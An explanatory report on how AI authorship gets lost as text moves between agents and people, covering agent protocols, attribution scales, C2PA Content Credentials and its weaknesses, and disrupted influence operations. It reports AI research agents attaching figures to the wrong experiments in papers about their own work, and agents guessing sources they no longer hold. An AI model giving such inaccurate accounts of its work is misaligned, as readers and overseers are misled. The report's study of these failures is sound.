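# Keeping AI authorship visible as text passes between agents and people

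## What it means for AI authorship to stay visible

AI authorship means that an AI system wrote all or part of a text. It stays visible as long as someone who meets the text can find this out, whether from a notice on the page, a mark that only software can read, or a record that somebody kept. A person who types a request into a chatbot knows where the answer came from, but someone who receives that answer later may not. A chain is the sequence of agents and people between a first draft and a reader. Each step in the chain is a handoff, in which an agent or a person receives a text and passes it on, changed or unchanged. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, who or what made it, and how it changed on the way.

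AI text is now common in public writing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Disclosures are much rarer, at least in the press. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a commercial detector to audit 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, and the detector classed about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found a disclosure in seven. The detector may have wrongly flagged some of the 200, so the true disclosure rate could be higher, though not by much unless the detector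 was badly wrong.

### Agents, and why their text reaches people second-hand

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, while a plain chatbot only answers. Definitions differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition with four conditions. The system must run with little human oversight. It must be able to break a broad objective into steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation, such as files or web forms, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty widely used products met these conditions and others on impact and availability.

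Thirteen of the thirty were platforms for automating business tasks, and these lengthen the chain most. On several of them, a new email or a changed database entry starts the agent, and no person takes part in the run. Six of the thirty, all business platforms, support a common protocol that lets one agent pass work to another. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40 per cent of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5 per cent in 2025. The projection does not measure how much text agents write, but it gives an idea of how common the arrangement is becoming.

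People, as well as agents, pass AI text along. In December, *Hi, how can I help?* (Stein, 2026) reported that Lewisham council in London had given its staff Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, without a published AI policy. Residents were using ChatGPT and similar tools to write complaints to public bodies, including the council. AI text can therefore both enter and leave such an office, with employees copying, trimming and forwarding it in between.

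### A briefing on a town's water

In a hypothetical case, a drafting agent writes a 600-token briefing, about 450 English words, on a town's water quality. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. A summarising agent from another company cuts the briefing to a 150-token paragraph. A council employee edits two sentences of the paragraph and pastes it into an email. A colleague who receives the email posts the paragraph on the council's website, where a news site finds it and publishes a machine translation.

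Nobody in this story meant to hide anything. The employee knew that an AI had written the summary, but may not have known that an AI had also written the briefing it was based on. The colleague received an email from a person and had no reason to doubt that the person had written it. By the time the paragraph reached the news site's readers, a third AI system had chosen all of its words, and it appeared under the name of a publisher that did not know about the first two systems.

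### Four questions inside "who wrote this?"

A resident who asks who wrote the paragraph on the council's website might want to know whether AI was involved, which model produced the words, which agent or account was using that model, or who takes responsibility for the text. Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others.

A yes-or-no answer rarely describes how AI was involved in a text. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls a statement such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" often true but weak, because it leaves open whether a model corrected the spelling or supplied the argument, and whether anybody checked the result. Xexéo would describe these matters separately, since a passage can be wholly AI-generated and carefully reviewed, or well documented and hardly reviewed. The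 wording and the ideas can also come from different sources. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of peer review, attributes each insight in a review to a human, an AI system or both, because existing detectors can mistake a human review that a model has polished for one that a model wrote. In the water-quality chain, the finished paragraph could read the same whether a chemist supplied every finding and the drafting agent only phrased them, or the agent picked the findings itself.

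The model is the trained system that produces the words, and an agent is what a developer builds around a model by adding tools, instructions and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty products they studied ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A reader who knew for certain which model produced a text would therefore still not know which of many agents was involved. The drafting agent and the summarising agent might well run on the same model, even though they come from different companies.

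Once the model is known, finding the particular agent or account behind it means combining evidence that different parties hold. Chocron and colleagues distinguish the vendor that hosts the model from the operator that deploys the agent and holds the account. Outsiders see what the agent does. The vendor sees the requests to its model and the account behind each one, but not what the agent does with the answers. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers pose the same difficulty and that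 existing methods can solve single cases, but they worry about the number of cases once agents act at machine speed.

Visible authorship also includes the person or organisation behind the text. An agent's principal is whoever it acts for, and in its guidance on the EU's AI Act the European Commission expects agents that deal with people to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they represent. But the principal may not be the one who answers to the reader. Xexéo recounts that scholarly publishers broadly agree that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility, so they hold the human authors accountable for the whole text, whatever tools they used. By the same reasoning, the council answers for its website even if it never learns where the briefing came from.

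Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, take the stricter view that nobody can settle responsibility before knowing which agent produced which part of the output. That seems right for an engineer who has to repair the system, or a court dividing blame between two suppliers. A resident with a complaint about the water page doesn't need that much detail, because the council's name is at the top. But the resident still cannot tell whether the drafting agent was working for the council or for a water company with an interest in how the results sounded.

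### Five ways of finding out

A visible label is the plainest way to show AI authorship. It is a notice of AI origin that a person can see or hear without a tool, such as a line above the council's paragraph. Anyone who copies the paragraph can leave out the label.

Signed metadata accompanies a file and describes its origin, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. The best-known version is Content Credentials, which follows an open standard called C2PA.

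A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers do not notice but a detector with the right key or method can find.

The vendor or the agent's operator can keep a separate record of what the model wrote, or a fingerprint of it, without changing the text. Someone can later compare a text against that record.

Style-based detectors estimate from the writing alone how likely it is that a model wrote it, so nobody has to prepare anything in advance. Their error rates vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues compared two detectors and found that one gave fewer false alarms than the other on government and university sites but more on commercial sites.

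Each of these methods depends on different people, so "visible" always means visible to someone in particular. The vendor's log may identify the account behind the water briefing beyond doubt while the town's residents don't know AI was involved. A label reaches the whole town, but residents have to trust the council that it is accurate. The methods also answer different questions. A label could in principle answer all four questions, a log can lead to an account, and style seldom shows more than a probability that AI was involved.

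The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* divides the work similarly. It assigns machine-readable marking to providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, and visible labelling to deployers, the organisations and professionals that use those systems. According to the news-industry standards body IPTC, the code combines signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark for the marks and makes fingerprinting or logging optional.

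### Why it matters, and what origin does not settle

The official case for visibility is largely about preventing deception and misplaced trust. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale among the risks, and add that people who know they are dealing with AI can avoid relying on it too heavily. A resident who thinks the council's own engineers wrote the water paragraph may trust it more than it deserves. The law covers this only in part, because the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system does not extend to those who receive its output from another person.

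Accountability suffers as well, and a British case from 2025 closely resembles the invented one. That October, a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police then gave the group a written report to help it reconsider the question. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

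According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable told MPs in December that the reference came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) describes an interviewee from the same force telling the police inspectorate that the match was the product of a Copilot search. The chief constable then wrote to the committee to correct the record. The committee accepted that he had not known and had not meant to mislead it, but criticised him for not finding out. One person's account in an interview brought the origin to light, almost three months after the report.

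Errors are also harder to correct at the source when nobody can tell where the text came from. Suppose the briefing gives a wrong figure for lead in the town's water. The news site can correct its translation and the council can correct its web page, but the drafting agent may repeat the figure in next month's briefing because no complaint reached whoever runs it. Xexéo describes how mistakes can spread the same way in scholarship, from an AI draft to a manuscript, then into print, and then into later literature reviews.

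Knowing that AI produced a piece of text doesn't establish whether it is true. The police report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam for an earlier Maccabi match at 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 for a different match, in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". A label reading "found with Copilot" might have prompted somebody to look up the West Ham match, but it would not have helped anyone catch the 5,000 figure. The basic checking that the Home Affairs Committee found missing could have caught both errors. Similarly, in the water-quality chain, every figure from the drafting agent could be right while one of the two sentences the employee edited contains a mistake.

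## What is lost when text is relayed, edited, summarised or merged

A handoff can change a text's wording, detach the record that came with it, or mislead the next reader about its source. These losses often occur separately. Pasting the water-quality briefing into an email drops the record but leaves the wording intact. If a translation is properly credited, readers can still find out where the text came from, even though all the wording has changed.

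### Handoff by handoff

A verbatim relay, in which a person forwards a whole file or an agent passes on a whole message, loses the least. The words stay the same, and the record of their source usually does too, because signed metadata travels with the file and a forwarded email normally still shows the earlier sender. But if software extracts the text from the file and puts it in a new message, the recipient gets the same words with only that software recorded as the sender.

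Copying and pasting text normally leaves the file's metadata behind, because the clipboard carries only the selected text and perhaps its formatting. Nian and colleagues describe pasting into reports and emails as the moment when agent text loses its link to the execution records, which ordinary text alone cannot restore. If the drafting agent's vendor kept a log, text pasted unchanged would be easy to match against it, but somebody would have to know which vendor to ask. A visible label survives pasting only if it is part of the selection, so a notice at the top of a chat window is lost.

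Light editing leaves most of the wording alone. The summarising agent's 150-token paragraph runs to about 110 words, or perhaps six sentences, so an employee who rewrites two of them has changed about a third. If a record is still attached, it describes the paragraph as it was before the edit. The edit changes what the next reader believes more than it changes the text, because two sentences in the employee's usual style can easily lead the colleague to think the employee wrote all six.

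A paraphrase replaces the wording throughout but keeps the points, often in the same order. A search for exact matches in a vendor's log then finds nothing, and a text watermark weakens or disappears, depending on how thorough the rewrite is. If a second model does the paraphrasing, the result has that model's style. A detector might then correctly flag AI involvement even though no trace of the first model remains.

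Summaries lose content as well as wording. To cut the briefing to a quarter of its length, the summarising agent has to choose what to keep. Suppose the briefing includes a line disclosing that an AI system drafted the text from the spring sampling results. That line contains nothing about lead or chlorine, so an agent told to extract the main findings has little reason to include it. What remains of the drafting agent's work is mostly its selection of facts, which can't be traced by a method that looks for patterns in wording.

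Translation changes almost all the words of a text while keeping nearly all its content. If the council's paragraph includes a sentence disclosing AI authorship, the translation system will probably translate that sentence too, so the disclosure can reach readers even if a signed record attached to the original page does not. Without that sentence, the news site's readers see a paragraph in their own language under the site's name, and they would have to find the council's page before they could ask about the agents involved.

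Merging is the hardest handoff to undo. If the summarising agent combines the briefing with a memo by the council's chemist, neither document's record correctly describes the merged paragraph, even if each was correct for the original. Figures are a particular risk because they come through unchanged but can end up attached to the wrong source.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments, and checked 256 numerical claims against the agents' files. Among the unsupported claims, about four in five used a number that existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic test that looks for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed figures.

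The agents were combining their own results, so the proportions may differ for office documents, but the same thing can easily happen there. A merged report can attribute a reading for lead at one treatment works to another. An officer who searches the two source documents for the number will find it, so the search won't reveal the mistake.

Software can rebuild some of the lost links if the files survive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number with the labels on possible sources. Human annotators agreed with its certifications in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and annotators could trace most of the rest by hand, so a failure to find the source is poor evidence that somebody invented the number. The council's colleague could not run such a check because she has only an email.

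The table assumes that nobody along the chain takes special care to preserve the source.

| Handoff | Wording | Attached record | Who the next reader thinks wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim relay | Unchanged | Usually stays | Often the real source |
| Copy and paste | Unchanged | Left behind | Whoever pasted it |
| Light editing | Mostly unchanged | Missing or out of date | The editor |
| Paraphrase | Replaced | Missing | The paraphraser |
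| Summary | Replaced and shortened | Missing | The summariser, or whoever sent the summary |
| Translation | Replaced | Missing, though a notice in the text may survive | The publisher |
| Merging | Mixed | Covers part of the text at best | One name for several sources |

### What agents record about each other

Agents lose sources in some ways that people do not. A language model works from its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it at each step. When the briefing reaches the summarising agent, software inserts it there as a message or as the result of a tool. The sender's name reaches the model only if the software inserts that too, and it reaches the next recipient only if the model repeats it. If, for illustration, each of these two steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the name would survive one handoff 81 per cent of the time and four handoffs 43 per cent of the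 time.

Attribution can also be lost during long jobs. When a job approaches the maximum context size, software commonly drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. The sender's name tends to appear early in an exchange, so it is among the first things at risk. The agent may then still have the lead figure but not its source. Asking the agent for the source won't help at that point, and it may well offer a plausible guess.

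Two open protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A, set out what agents and tools send each other, but neither has a standard place for the original author of a text. MCP connects a program on the agent's side, the client, to a program that offers outside tools or data, the server. The two used to identify themselves once, at the start of a session. The 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed that exchange, and clients should now identify themselves with every request and servers with every result.

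This makes individual messages easier to follow in a log, but it gives little information about the sender. In the example request that accompanied the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the client gives its name as "my-app" and its version as 1.0. Under the specification, senders fill in these fields themselves and may leave them out. The protocol does not verify them, and developers should not rely on them for security decisions.

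The fields also cover only the two programs in direct contact. If a server obtained the briefing from another agent, no standard field holds that agent's name. Servers can also annotate content, but the Model Context Protocol defines annotations only for the intended audience, the content's importance and the time of its last change.

A2A is a protocol for agents that give work to other agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has each agent that accepts work publish an Agent Card describing its identity, its skills and how to reach it. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 lets software verify a signature on the card. The Agentic AI Foundation dates that version to March 2026. The signature covers the card but not any text the agent later sends.

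Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent". "User" means the side that made the request, which can also be an agent, so one agent's writing can reach another labelled "user". Google Cloud lists the message's other fields, which hold identifiers, the content, free-form metadata and the names of any extensions, but there is no field for the original author.

The gap also exists because A2A deliberately keeps agents opaque to one another. They can exchange results without revealing their plans or tools, and companies have good commercial reasons to want this. But it also means that a drafting agent that subcontracts half the briefing does not have to say so. The A2A Protocol also lets a server return a shortened task history with only the most recent messages, which leaves out any statement of origin in the opening message.

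Developers could already add an "original author" field, because A2A messages have room for free-form metadata and MCP lets vendors define their own fields. The drafting agent could send this field with the briefing, but the summarising agent's software would have to recognise it and pass it on, which neither protocol requires. MCP also reserves space for trace identifiers, which help engineers with access to all the logs connect related requests across several systems. A resident reading the council's website never sees these identifiers.

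Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Towards an Agent-First Web*. Their comparison of earlier work lists both protocols as not addressing provenance, although only their own proposal gets full marks. They propose a signed chain that would record each text's origin and how closely people supervised it. They worry mainly that agents increasingly read AI-written pages to write new ones, so that web content drifts further from anything a person has checked.

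### When an edited draft changes authors

Even a perfect record of the handoffs would not settle what to call the result. Two AIs wrote the council's paragraph, and a human employee rewrote two of its six sentences. It is unclear whether the paragraph would still be an AI text if the employee had rewritten four sentences, or all six.

When a person edits AI-written text, the percentage of words changed provides no natural cut-off for deciding when the text is no longer the AI's. It also doesn't measure how the changes affect the meaning. Replacing "elevated" with "high" throughout changes many words without altering any findings, while adding a single "not" can reverse the conclusion. The same problem arises when a model polishes every line of a chemist's draft but leaves the claims alone. Style detectors are also least dependable on text that mixes human and AI writing.

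Xexéo cites the US Copyright Office's view that copyright protection for AI-assisted work depends on sufficient human authorship and control over the expression. Prompts alone may not be enough. This standard helps settle who can own a text, but it doesn't help a resident decide whether to believe the lead figure.

Xexéo therefore grades each passage on three separate scales instead of one. Form covers changes to an existing text, Generation covers how the passage was produced, and Evaluation covers how it was reviewed.

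| Level | Form | Generation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No changes | No generative AI | No review |
| 1 | Spelling and punctuation | AI completes phrases | Automated checks only |
| 2 | Grammar | AI text from a simple prompt | A person reviews part |
| 3 | Local style | AI text from a detailed prompt | A person reviews everything |
| 4 | Overall structure | AI text from a long conversation | Several stages, or independent checks |
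| 5 | – | AI text from a designed process with several steps | – |

The drafting agent's original briefing might score F0, G5 and E0, meaning that a multi-step AI process produced it and nobody changed or reviewed it. Summarising reorganises the whole text, which raises Form to 4. If the employee checked only the two edited sentences, the paragraph on the council's website would be F4, G5, E2. These scores are much more informative than "AI was used". For example, a resident could tell from the E2 that nobody at the council had reviewed the whole paragraph.

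The employee probably couldn't have produced this code, though. Someone who believes that a person wrote the briefing, and knows only that an AI tool summarised it, would honestly choose G2, the code for text from a simple prompt. The code would then omit the drafting agent, although nobody had made a false statement. A fuller version of the scheme can record the tools involved and supporting evidence, but the employee cannot enter a tool that no earlier message mentioned.

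The Form scale does not distinguish a person restructuring an AI draft from an AI system restructuring a person's draft. A higher score on the Generation scale does not mean less human involvement, since a writer can have more influence through a long conversation than through a one-line prompt. Xexéo partly addresses these gaps with three optional scales, which cover why the writer used AI, who directed the process, and whether anyone could reconstruct it. The purpose scale matters most for mixed authorship, because a model can supply a text's argument even when a person later rewrites every sentence.

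Coding a text takes more work as scales are added. The three core scales allow 150 combinations, and all six allow 18,750. Xexéo acknowledges the risk of fatigue, inconsistency and "false precision", and calls for tests of whether different people give the same text the same codes.

The article's worked example suggests that they might not. It rates the article's traceability as T2 (partial records) in one passage and T3 (full logs and drafts) in a later one. The article also claims E3 (full human review) because its author had reviewed the conceptual structure and main claims, which sounds closer to E2 (partial review). If the inventor of the scales wavers between neighbouring levels, a busy council employee will too.

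Xexéo suggests that communities decide which scales each kind of document needs, with the core three for a short classroom essay and all six for work that has to withstand an audit. For everyday office text, even three may be too many. Writing software could fill in much of the Generation score automatically, since it can detect when a user calls on a model. Only people can say how carefully they read the result, so Evaluation is probably the one scale worth asking them about. Their answer would still have to stay with the paragraph, and an editor tidying up a council web page is likely to delete a short code at the end.

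### Seven journalists who did not exist

Most people who leave out a label have milder motives than the operators of the two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that OpenAI describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). In the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the US-Iran conflict to online publications.

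Antoniuk (2026) covered the findings for the news site The Record in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish their longer articles, to help with pitches to editors and internal reports, and to mass-produce social media comments in Persian and English.

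One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces the name from an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper to similar articles in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. The operators had forged the byline, which is one of the few pieces of provenance that publishers routinely keep when they reprint an article.

An AI label would have exposed little of this. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles but may have written the first drafts themselves, in which case "edited with AI" would have been accurate. The more important deception was about who was behind the articles, and readers would still have believed that a freelance writer called Hoskins wrote them.

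The evidence that exposed the operation came from outside the articles. According to Antoniuk, the accounts appeared to originate in Iran, mostly used prompts in Persian, and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. An editor who received only a pitch and a polished column had none of this information. Even OpenAI, which had the best view of the operation, banned the accounts without identifying the people or organisations responsible.

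The forged bylines were probably worth the effort, because the social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies, whereas one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

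## Content Credentials and other signed metadata

An editor who received a column from "Ervin B. Hoskins" had only a byline to identify the author. Anyone can type a byline, but signed metadata is harder to forge. Content Credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The credentials began with photographs and video, and C2PA (2026) did not add a method for plain text until version 2.3 of its specification.

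### Making and checking a manifest

A manifest is the signed record inside Content Credentials. Suppose the drafting agent saves its water-quality briefing as a PDF, using software that supports the standard. The software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. At least one assertion must list actions taken on the file, starting with whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If a model generated the content, that entry also includes a code identifying it as the output of a trained algorithm.

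Next, the software computes a hash of the file, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character. Because the manifest has to be inside the same file and can't contain its own hash, the calculation skips the bytes where the manifest will go. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact file.

The software then creates a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. It attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner and the authority vouching for that identity. It should also get a time stamp from an outside service, because a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires.

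The reader's software works through the same steps in reverse. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, recomputes the hash of each assertion, and then recomputes the hash of the file. If somebody has altered the figure for lead, the file's hash will not match the recorded one.

C2PA distinguishes three results for a manifest. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has an intact signature made while the certificate was in date, and the check found no revocation. A trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on a list the reader's software accepts. The list matters because anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it.

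A signer may be responsible for only some of the assertions in a manifest. The claim lists "created" assertions, which are attributed to the signer, separately from "gathered" assertions, which came from somewhere else. If a council employee typed "written by our water team" into a form, that statement would be a gathered assertion, and the signature would show only that somebody had supplied it.

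### Ingredients

When software makes a file out of other files, the new file's manifest can list the older ones as ingredients. C2PA describes three kinds of ingredient in its implementation guidance. A parent is an earlier version of the same file, such as the summary the employee opens and edits. A component is a piece placed inside a larger work. An input is anything given to a generative model, including a prompt or the briefing the summarising agent read.

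Software that adds an ingredient must check the ingredient's manifest and record the result. It should also copy that manifest into the new file, so the latest file can hold manifests going back to the first draft. If every tool in the water-quality chain took part, the council's web page would list the employee's version as its parent, that version would list the summary, and the summary would list the briefing as an input. A resident with the right software could see that two AI systems had worked on the text before the employee did.

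The stack can have gaps, though. C2PA recommends copying the older manifests but doesn't require it, and an ingredient that arrives without a manifest is recorded with its origin unknown. C2PA also advises against replacing a file's whole stack, but accepts that this is sometimes appropriate, such as when a publisher wants to leave only its own publishing information. A news agency might have good reasons to do that with a photograph, but if the council did it with the water paragraph, the record of the AI steps would disappear and the page would still have a valid manifest.

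### What a valid signature proves

A trusted manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements and that the protected part of the file has not changed since. The holder is usually a product or the company behind it. C2PA's own list is for certificates issued to hardware and software, and version 2.0 of the specification removed the fields that identified people. A manifest on the briefing could therefore name the drafting agent's vendor without showing whether the council or a water company ordered the work. C2PA suggests a separate identity assertion, with its own signature, for people and organisations that want to put their names to a file, and an agent's principal could use one.

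A signed statement can be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest claiming human authorship can pass the cryptographic checks even when a model generated the image. With text, this could happen without any dishonesty. If an employee retyped a chatbot's answer in a word processor that supports C2PA, the manifest would record a document created in that word processor. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that cryptography cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, adds that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. If the signed briefing has the wrong figure for lead, the signature guarantees only that the figure is unchanged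 from what the agent wrote.

Readers can learn even less from a missing manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent". A paragraph without one could have been written by a person or by a model whose vendor doesn't sign its output, or it could have lost its manifest as it was passed along.

Researchers also dispute whether the signature provides even the limited assurance it is meant to provide. C2PA (2025) stresses that its specification builds on established technology such as X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but find flaws in how the specification combines the cryptographic components.

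In one of the researchers' examples, a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also changed the location data in a signed photograph from a Google phone, and a checking tool did not detect the change because the hash did not cover those bytes. They replaced time stamps without detection as well. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems. They report that version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

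Most of these attacks require someone who intends to deceive, and nobody in the water-quality chain does. A bigger concern for the council is that credentials can stop validating over time. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A public body that must keep its records for years could end up with an archive of manifests that no longer validate.

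### Attaching a manifest to text

How well a manifest stays with a text depends mainly on the format. A PDF or Office document can hold one inside the file, as a photograph can. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three other methods in version 2.4, which are for web pages, structured text such as source code, and plain text. The method for structured text, *c2pa-structured-text*, puts a marked block in a comment or in the front matter, the settings at the top of some documents.

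| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or Office document | Inside the file | Somebody copies the text out |
| Web page | In the page's hidden header, in full or as a link | Somebody copies the text off the page |
| Source code, Markdown | In a comment or the front matter | Somebody leaves out or deletes the block |
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | Somebody copies only part, or software removes the characters |

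The plain-text method is the only one that C2PA designed to survive copying and pasting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA can write any manifest as a string of selectors, one for each byte. The clipboard copies the selectors along with the visible text.

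The hash still has to match when the text arrives. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, an independent implementation of the method, the checking software first removes the hidden string and then normalises the rest, so that two ways of encoding the same accented letter count as equal. Normalising doesn't undo changes to line breaks or quotation marks, so the check fails if a plain-text email program breaks long lines or a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones.

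Copying only the first half of a signed text leaves the manifest behind, while copying only the second half includes a manifest that no longer matches the text. An email that quotes two signed passages also fails, because Encypher's checker reports an error when it finds more than one hidden manifest in a text. This is a serious limitation for office writing, where people constantly combine text from different sources.

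The hidden string can also be much longer than the text. An example in the C2PA specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for a manifest. A manifest of that size would add more than 4,000 invisible characters to the council's paragraph, which has perhaps 700 visible ones. An online form with a limit of 1,000 characters would reject the combined text, and security software may delete long runs of invisible characters as suspicious.

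C2PA itself recommends the method only where no other is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors, although the characters themselves are legitimate. They accept that it probably won't disrupt searching or displaying text, but they question whether metadata belongs in plain text at all. They also report that Microsoft planned to argue that the EU's marking duty should exclude plain text. Microsoft's researchers were similarly cautious, and Young and colleagues limit secure metadata for text to formats with a place for it, such as Office documents and PDFs.

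### The signed briefing on its way to the website

Suppose the drafting agent's vendor signs the PDF of the water-quality briefing. The summarising agent's software opens the PDF, extracts the text and passes it to its model. Unless that software also supports C2PA, the manifest stays in the PDF and the provenance record ends there, before any person has handled the text.

If the software does support C2PA, it can list the briefing as an input, sign the 150-token paragraph and attach the hidden characters. The employee then rewrites two sentences. An editing program that follows the standard would add a new manifest with the summary as its parent. An ordinary program would leave the old characters at the end of the edited paragraph, and a validator would report a mismatch. The mismatch suggests that an earlier version was signed, but a reader could easily take it for evidence of tampering.

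Emailing the paragraph causes the formatting problems already described. When the colleague copies it into the council's publishing system, her selection may miss the invisible string, and she can't tell by looking. The council could sign the finished web page, but unless its manifest lists the earlier text as an ingredient, the recorded history would begin with the council. The news site's translation system then writes a new text, which has no connection to the earlier manifests unless the system records the page as an input.

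### What platforms keep and show

Social media audits show what happens to credentials under good technical conditions. The audits cover images and video, whose credentials have had industry support for longer than those for text and don't depend on invisible characters.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI. They then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video is a small sample, but the same result on all eight platforms doesn't look like chance, particularly as Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on C2PA's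 steering committee and together own four of the best-known platforms.

That autumn, the publication Indicator tested how often platforms label AI content, regardless of what happens to the metadata. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

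Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that did not improve.

Some of the failures came from the tools that made the files. Meta's AI did not seem to attach Content Credentials. IPTC explains that Meta's AI used an older, unsigned field for the type of source, which Instagram recognised in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies used the C2PA format. Whether a file has credentials can also depend on how a person saves it. The news site The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without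 them.

A platform can also read the credentials without telling its users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Lawmakers have started to respond. A California law requires large platforms to make such information available, and the EU's code of practice includes a rule against removing marks.

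The improvement between the two audits suggests that platforms could prevent much of the metadata loss on social media if they made the effort. Preventing it is harder for the water paragraph, which passes through a clipboard, an email program and a publishing system, because most of the people using them have never heard of C2PA.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA addresses stripped metadata by keeping a second copy of the manifest in an online manifest repository and linking the content itself to that copy through a "soft binding". This can be an invisible watermark that contains an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a code that is computed from the content and stays nearly the same after small changes.

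For a photograph, the software adds the watermark, records it in the manifest and sends a copy of the manifest to the repository. If a social media platform later strips the metadata and shrinks the picture, a reader's browser tool can still extract the identifier from the watermark and fetch the stored manifest. To detect a watermark that somebody has transferred to another picture, the tool can compare the picture's fingerprint with one stored in the manifest.

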